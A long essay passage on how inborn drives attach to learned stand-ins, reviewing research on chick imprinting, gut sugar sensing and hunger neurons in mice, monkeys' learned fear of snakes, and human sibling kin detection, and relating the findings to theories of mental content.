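Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and their colleagues studied imprinting in chicks that hatched in the dark. They typically showed a day-old chick one rotating object and later let it choose between that object and another. They measured preference as the percentage of the chick's approach that was toward the familiar object, so 50 means no preference and 100 means the chick approached only that object.

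*Mechanisms of avian imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) describes a 1985 experiment in which Bolhuis, Johnson and Horn showed chicks a stuffed jungle fowl hen (the chicken's presumed wild ancestor), a red box or only white light. They tested the chicks' choice between hen and box either 2 or 24 hours later. Training on either object made chicks favour it more than the light-only chicks did, by about the same amount at both times. But all three groups, even the one trained on the box, favoured the hen more at 24 hours than at 2.

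Chicks develop a preference for hens at about two days old, whether or not they have seen one. Two hours in a running wheel in the dark is enough to trigger it, but it doesn't appear in chicks left undisturbed in a dark incubator.

Johnson and Horn took stuffed hens apart to find out what the chicks liked about them. The chicks preferred an intact hen only when the alternative had no recognisable hen features left. They didn't prefer a whole hen to an object with just a hen's head and neck, a stuffed duck, or even a polecat, which is a predator. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* points out that the original evidence that the head matters was mostly failures to find a preference, which is weak support. But according to McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, later work identified the critical feature as the natural arrangement of the eyes and mouth.

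The learned preference depends on a small region of the chick's forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium, or IMM. If experimenters destroy it on both sides before training, the chick doesn't acquire a preference for the object it sees, and if they do so shortly after training, the chick keeps little of the preference it had. Yet chicks with the same damage still develop the inborn preference for hens. The first hint came from a survey of several experiments, in which the damage eliminated preferences for boxes and cylinders but only weakened the preference for a stuffed hen.

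A chick with an intact IMM can also learn to recognise a particular hen. After 200 minutes with one stuffed hen, it prefers that hen to another with similar plumage. A chick without an IMM still approaches hens but shows no such preference, so its attachment follows only the inborn cue. Bolhuis adds that these chicks could still learn a task rewarded with a view of the object they had trained on. Presumably they found the object rewarding because it was bright and moving, even though they couldn't recognise it.

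*Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers electrically stimulated chicks' IMM instead of showing them a training object. The stimulation lasted five hours in total, at either 1.5 or 4.5 pulses per second. When the researchers later showed the chicks flashing lights, the chicks approached the light that flashed at the rate of their own stimulation. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain didn't have this effect. The chicks' attachment therefore depended on a state that the researchers had produced in the IMM.

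Sleep also affects this learned state. In another experiment, chicks saw a red box for two hours in total. One group then rested in the dark for six hours before a turning wheel kept disturbing them for another six, and the other group had the disturbance first. The chicks that rested first had an average preference score of about 85, while those that rested second scored 56, which is not reliably different from no preference. By the end, the response of IMM neurons to the box had roughly doubled in the first group but had returned to about its starting level in the second. Both groups had the same training and the same opportunity to rest, so the difference in attachment seems to come from whether the memory lasted.

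These findings partly fit Byrnes's sketch of imprinting, in which an inborn detector trains a recogniser. But the detector for heads can't be the only trainer, because chicks learn to prefer a headless red box even after their preference for hens has appeared. Some cruder response to conspicuous objects must also be able to train the recogniser. Learning also doesn't stop as permanently as the sketch suggests. Chicks that had imprinted on a green ball came to prefer a blue one after long exposure to it, and chicks that had started with blue could switch to green. Their first preference tended to return later.

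A chick therefore has one attachment to a cue and another to a learned stand-in for its mother, and the two can draw it towards different objects. Neither attachment tracks the mother herself, because the chick never gets any information that the box is not its mother. The growing preference for heads comes closest to a correction, since it draws even chicks trained on the box towards hens.

### Sugar without sweetness

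Food offers a better chance for correction, because the gut can detect what the animal has swallowed. What Neander's theory implies about sweetness depends partly on whether gut signals also reach the reward circuit. Experiments on mice show that these signals affect what the animal learns to want.

To study sugar without sweetness, researchers use mice that lack a gene called *Trpm5* and can't taste sweet things. Ivan de Araujo and colleagues reported in 2008 that such mice still learn to prefer sugar. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes a later experiment in which sweet-blind mice received sugar on one side and the sweetener sucralose on the other, on alternate days. Two control groups then showed preferences of 70 and 79 per cent for the side where the sugar had been. A third group, in which the experimenters had destroyed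 a class of neurons in the hypothalamus, scored 50 per cent, which is no preference. (Its difference from one of the control groups fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance.)

A side of a cage is neither sweet nor nutritious, so the control mice were following a learned stand-in. They had learned it without the cue we might have thought essential to liking sugar.

In 2020, Tan and colleagues traced a pathway that could explain this. According to the review *Learning of food preferences*, they gave ordinary mice a 48-hour choice between a glucose solution and a solution of acesulfame K, a calorie-free sweetener. The mice drank similar amounts of both at first but strongly preferred glucose by the end. Glucose in the intestine activated a group of brainstem neurons, but the sweetener did not, and cutting the vagus nerve in the neck blocked the response. *Sweet Taste Is Complex*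 reports that silencing this pathway prevented mice from developing a preference for sugar but left their inborn attraction to sweetness intact. The chick experiments likewise removed a learned preference without removing an inborn one.

The learned preference seems to depend on what the gut's sugar sensor detects rather than on energy. The sensor is a protein called SGLT1, which transports glucose and certain similar molecules. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that in mice without this protein, no neurons of the vagus nerve responded to sugar in the intestine, although they still responded to fat. The body can't use MDG, one of these similar molecules, for energy, but it activated the same brainstem neurons, and mice came to prefer it to acesulfame K much as they had come to prefer glucose. Fructose does provide energy, but the review of food preferences reports that it did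 not stimulate the gut cells that signal to the vagus.

Evolution seems to have supplemented sweet taste with a second cue in the gut. In a mouse's natural food, a molecule that SGLT1 transports is a good sign of energy, and probably a more reliable one than sweetness. On Neander's theory, the gut's signal would be about molecules of that kind, so it would be accurate when MDG triggered it. On Millikan's theory, the signal would be about energy, so it would be inaccurate when MDG triggered it, just as the tongue's signal is inaccurate when a sweetener triggers it.

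The pathway is still in dispute. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* found that the vagus responds to sucralose, acesulfame K and saccharin in the intestine as well as to sugars. Gut cells may signal sugars and sweeteners to the nerve differently, since blocking one kind of connection between the cells and the nerve stopped mice from showing a learned preference for sugar over sucralose. In several other studies, animals whose vagus had been cut below the diaphragm still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose. If there is a second route to the brain, it might depend on the energy the body extracts, and the drive would then follow its object more closely.

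At least one route from the gut reaches parts of the brain that learn. In *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication*, Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025) showed that glucose in the intestine activates the frontal cortex through the vagus nerve and dopamine. It is less clear whether any of this governs what people eat. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, a 2026 review, says the animal experiments don't establish that the same mechanisms determine children's choices.

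### Hunger neurons at the sight of food

The gut's signal comes after the animal has started eating, but some hunger circuits respond earlier. AgRP neurons are a small group of cells in the hypothalamus that become more active the longer an animal goes without food. Stimulating them makes a mouse look for food and eat a great deal, and a mouse may starve if they are silenced. According to *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, the traditional view was that hormones in the blood control these cells. If so, the cells should stay active until a meal restores the hormones to their earlier levels.

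In 2015, Yiming Chen and colleagues and Nicholas Betley and colleagues recorded from AgRP neurons in freely moving mice and found that the neurons quietened within seconds when a hungry mouse saw or smelled food. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* notes that this often happens before the first bite and that the neurons then stay quiet for the whole meal.

An inborn reaction to the smell of food might explain some of this, but probably not all of it. *Sense of Smell as the Central Driver of Pavlovian Appetite Behavior* reports that the response in Chen's recordings depended on how appetising and energy-rich the food was, not just on whether food was available. A mouse can't see how much energy a food contains, so if the neurons respond more to a richer food before the mouse has tasted it, they presumably receive information that depends on what the mouse has learned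 about that food.

The drive responds to this learned information at first, but only as a provisional stand-in for what reaches the gut. *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* explains that the sight of food can reduce the neurons' activity, but feedback from the gut is necessary to keep it low after the animal has eaten. A mouse that ate food that looked rich but contained no nutrients should therefore soon be hungry again.

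The arrangement resembles Byrnes's thought assessors, but the recordings don't show that the learned information comes from the cortex or that the brain has a separate assessor for it.

They also make it harder to understand how AgRP neurons cause eating, since the neurons are quiet while the animal eats. One proposal is that the neurons send a long-lasting chemical signal that keeps the animal eating after they stop firing. Betley and colleagues thought that the neurons' activity is unpleasant and that animals learn to do whatever ends it. In their experiments, mice came to prefer flavours and places they had encountered while the experimenters silenced the neurons. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* likewise found that briefly inhibiting these cells helps mice learn about a particular setting.

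If the drop in the neurons' activity is itself a reward, a cue that the mouse has learned to associate with food could teach it to value other cues. For example, the sight of a food pellet would reduce the neurons' activity, and the mouse would come to like the corner where it found the pellet. Without signals from the gut to correct this learning, the mouse could come to prefer things that have little to do with food.

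It is also hard to say what AgRP neurons' activity is about. If it means "the body lacks energy", then its drop when the mouse sees food is an error, because the mouse is still just as short of energy. The activity makes more sense as one of Millikan's directive signals, with a content like "find food", because such a signal should stop once the mouse has found some.

### Toy snakes and flowers

The body can check whether a learned cue for food actually led to nourishment. But an animal that had to be bitten before it feared snakes might not survive the bite, so it would do better to learn the fear from others.

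Rhesus monkeys raised in laboratories often do not fear snakes. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* describes an experiment by Susan Mineka and colleagues (1984), in which six such monkeys watched their parents react to real, toy and model snakes. Five of the six quickly became afraid of snakes, and their fear carried over to new settings.

On its own, this result could mean that another monkey's fear sets off an inborn alarm, which trains the observer to fear whatever the other monkey is looking at. In 1989, Michael Cook and Mineka tested whether monkeys would learn to fear any object in this way. They edited films so that the same kind of frightened behaviour seemed to be a reaction either to a toy snake or to flowers. Monkeys that watched the snake films became afraid of toy snakes, but those that watched the flower films did not become afraid of flowers.

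The advantage of snakes seems to be specific to learning fear. Cook and Mineka found that monkeys did about as well with either kind of image when they had to learn which image led to food. This is evidence against the objection that snakes are simply easier to notice.

The monkeys became afraid only when the snake's appearance was combined with another monkey's fear. This resembles Shea's example of the insect that relies on both a gene and its surroundings. A monkey may inherit the information that long, thin, coiling things are worth fearing, but that information is too weak to frighten it without current evidence, which its parents' reactions provide.

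In a further study by Mineka and Cook, some monkeys first watched another monkey behave calmly with snakes. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* reports that when these observers later saw a monkey that was frightened of a snake, they acquired less fear than usual or none. According to *Inhibition of Vicariously Learned Fear in Children Using Positive Modeling*, Mineka and Cook called this immunization. The paper also describes a possible explanation, which is that an animal that has often met something without consequences is slower to learn that it predicts danger.

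The monkeys' fear attaches to a learned stand-in for danger rather than to danger itself, since they feared a harmless toy snake. An inborn bias towards certain visual features limits which stand-ins the fear can attach to. Most important for Turner's argument, evolution could make a fear of snakes likely by building in only a sensitivity to certain shapes and a reaction to frightened companions, without a circuit that detects the thought of a snake.

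### Brothers and sisters

Kinship is harder to detect than snakes or sugar because it has no smell or shape of its own. Yet knowing who your close relatives are lets you help them and avoid having children with them. In 1891, the anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who grow up together lose sexual interest in each other. If he was right, the same should happen to unrelated people who grow up together.

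Two well-known cases seem to confirm this. In Israeli kibbutzim, children raised in the same communal group rarely married each other. In Taiwan, some families adopted a young girl who would later marry their son, and these couples had fewer children than other couples and more often divorced or were unfaithful.

But marriage records are only indirect evidence about desire. Taiwanese couples might have been unhappy because the adopted girl had a low position in the household. In 2009, the sociologists Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed people who had grown up in kibbutzim and found that many had been attracted to members of their group and that outright aversion was uncommon. If their memories are accurate, growing up together has a weaker effect than the marriage records suggest, or something else kept the kibbutz children from marrying each other.

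Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, looked for more direct evidence. They proposed that the brain calculates a "kinship index" for each familiar person, an estimate of how closely that person is related to you. The index then affects both how much you help the person and how averse you are to sex with them. It depends on two cues:

- If you saw your mother caring for a newborn baby, the index for that baby is high.
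- Otherwise, the index rises gradually with the number of years you live with the other child while you are growing up.

The first cue is more reliable, but younger siblings can't use it because they weren't alive when their mother was caring for their older siblings.

Lieberman and colleagues argue that evolution must specify these cues in advance, because people could learn which cues indicate relatedness only if they already knew who their relatives were. This is essentially Byrnes's grounding problem. Their proposed solution also resembles his, in that an inborn response to cues attaches to a learned representation of a particular person.

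More than 600 people answered questionnaires about their brothers and sisters. They reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month, and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Some rated their disgust at the thought of sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked 19 acts, including incest between strangers, by how wrong they were. The researchers then measured how strongly each answer correlated with years of living together:

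| Measure | Correlation without the newborn cue | Correlation with the newborn cue |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, by ranking | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, by rating (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

Among people without the newborn cue, those who had lived with a sibling for longer were more helpful and more averse to incest. Among people with the cue, helpfulness and aversion were generally high, and the number of years lived together made no significant difference. People without the cue needed roughly 14 to 18 years of living together to reach the same levels.

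The similar pattern across such different measures is some evidence that a single estimate underlies them. Lieberman and colleagues also checked whether the number of years spent with a sibling merely reflected a stable or traditional family. Moral opposition to incest increased with the years a person had spent with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not of the same sex. Time spent with a sibling predicted generosity towards that sibling, but not generosity in general.

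A weakness of the study is that the researchers never observed whether anyone saw a mother caring for a baby. They counted the cue as present if someone had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same biological mother, so the measure includes a belief about kinship. The researchers reply that the combination predicted helping better than either part alone. That makes their interpretation more plausible but doesn't show that seeing the mother with the baby was what mattered.

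Later findings are mixed. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* also found that living together mattered more than genetic relatedness. But *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found an effect of time lived with a same-sex sibling but not with an opposite-sex one, the reverse of the 2007 result. Researchers also disagree about whether early childhood matters more than later years. Lieberman and colleagues found that total time living together generally predicted the answers better than the age at which people began living together. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (Luo, 2011) found that among men without the newborn cue, those within about three years of their sister's age had a stronger aversion to incest, which Luo interprets as support for a sensitive period.

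### Belief and the kinship cues

Most people who grow up with a brother also believe he is their brother, so growing up together might affect them only through that belief. Lieberman and colleagues tried to separate the two in people with older siblings. Years of living together still predicted all three measures of aversion to incest after they controlled for belief, but belief predicted none of the measures once they controlled for years of living together.

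Belief, however, predicted helping even with the years held constant (a correlation of 0.29), while the effect of the years shrank to 0.12 and was no longer clearly significant. People seem to use what they know about their families when they decide whom to help, but this knowledge has little effect on whom they find sexually repellent. That makes sense if helping is partly deliberate and disgust is not. The difference also means that the two reactions can't depend on a kinship index alone.

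The researchers also looked at people with older step-siblings or adoptive siblings, who know that they aren't blood relatives. Years of living together still correlated with helping (0.38, from 22 pairs of siblings) and with men's disgust (0.47, from 16 pairs). This shows that the cues have an effect even when people believe they are unrelated. But because everyone in these groups held that belief, the correlations can't show whether belief also has an effect, so they don't establish Lieberman and colleagues' conclusion that the cues "trump" belief. Testing that conclusion would require comparing far larger numbers of step-siblings and full siblings who had lived together for equally long.

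For aversion to incest, the evidence suggests that the drive follows a learned stand-in. A man may feel the aversion towards his sister when he is 40 and they live in different cities, although neither of the original cues is present. He can still recognise her, and his brain retains whatever it attached to her while they were growing up. In Millikan's terms, that attachment has the derived function of tracking one particular woman as his kin. If he learned that she was adopted, his aversion would probably change little, though he might think differently about giving her a kidney.
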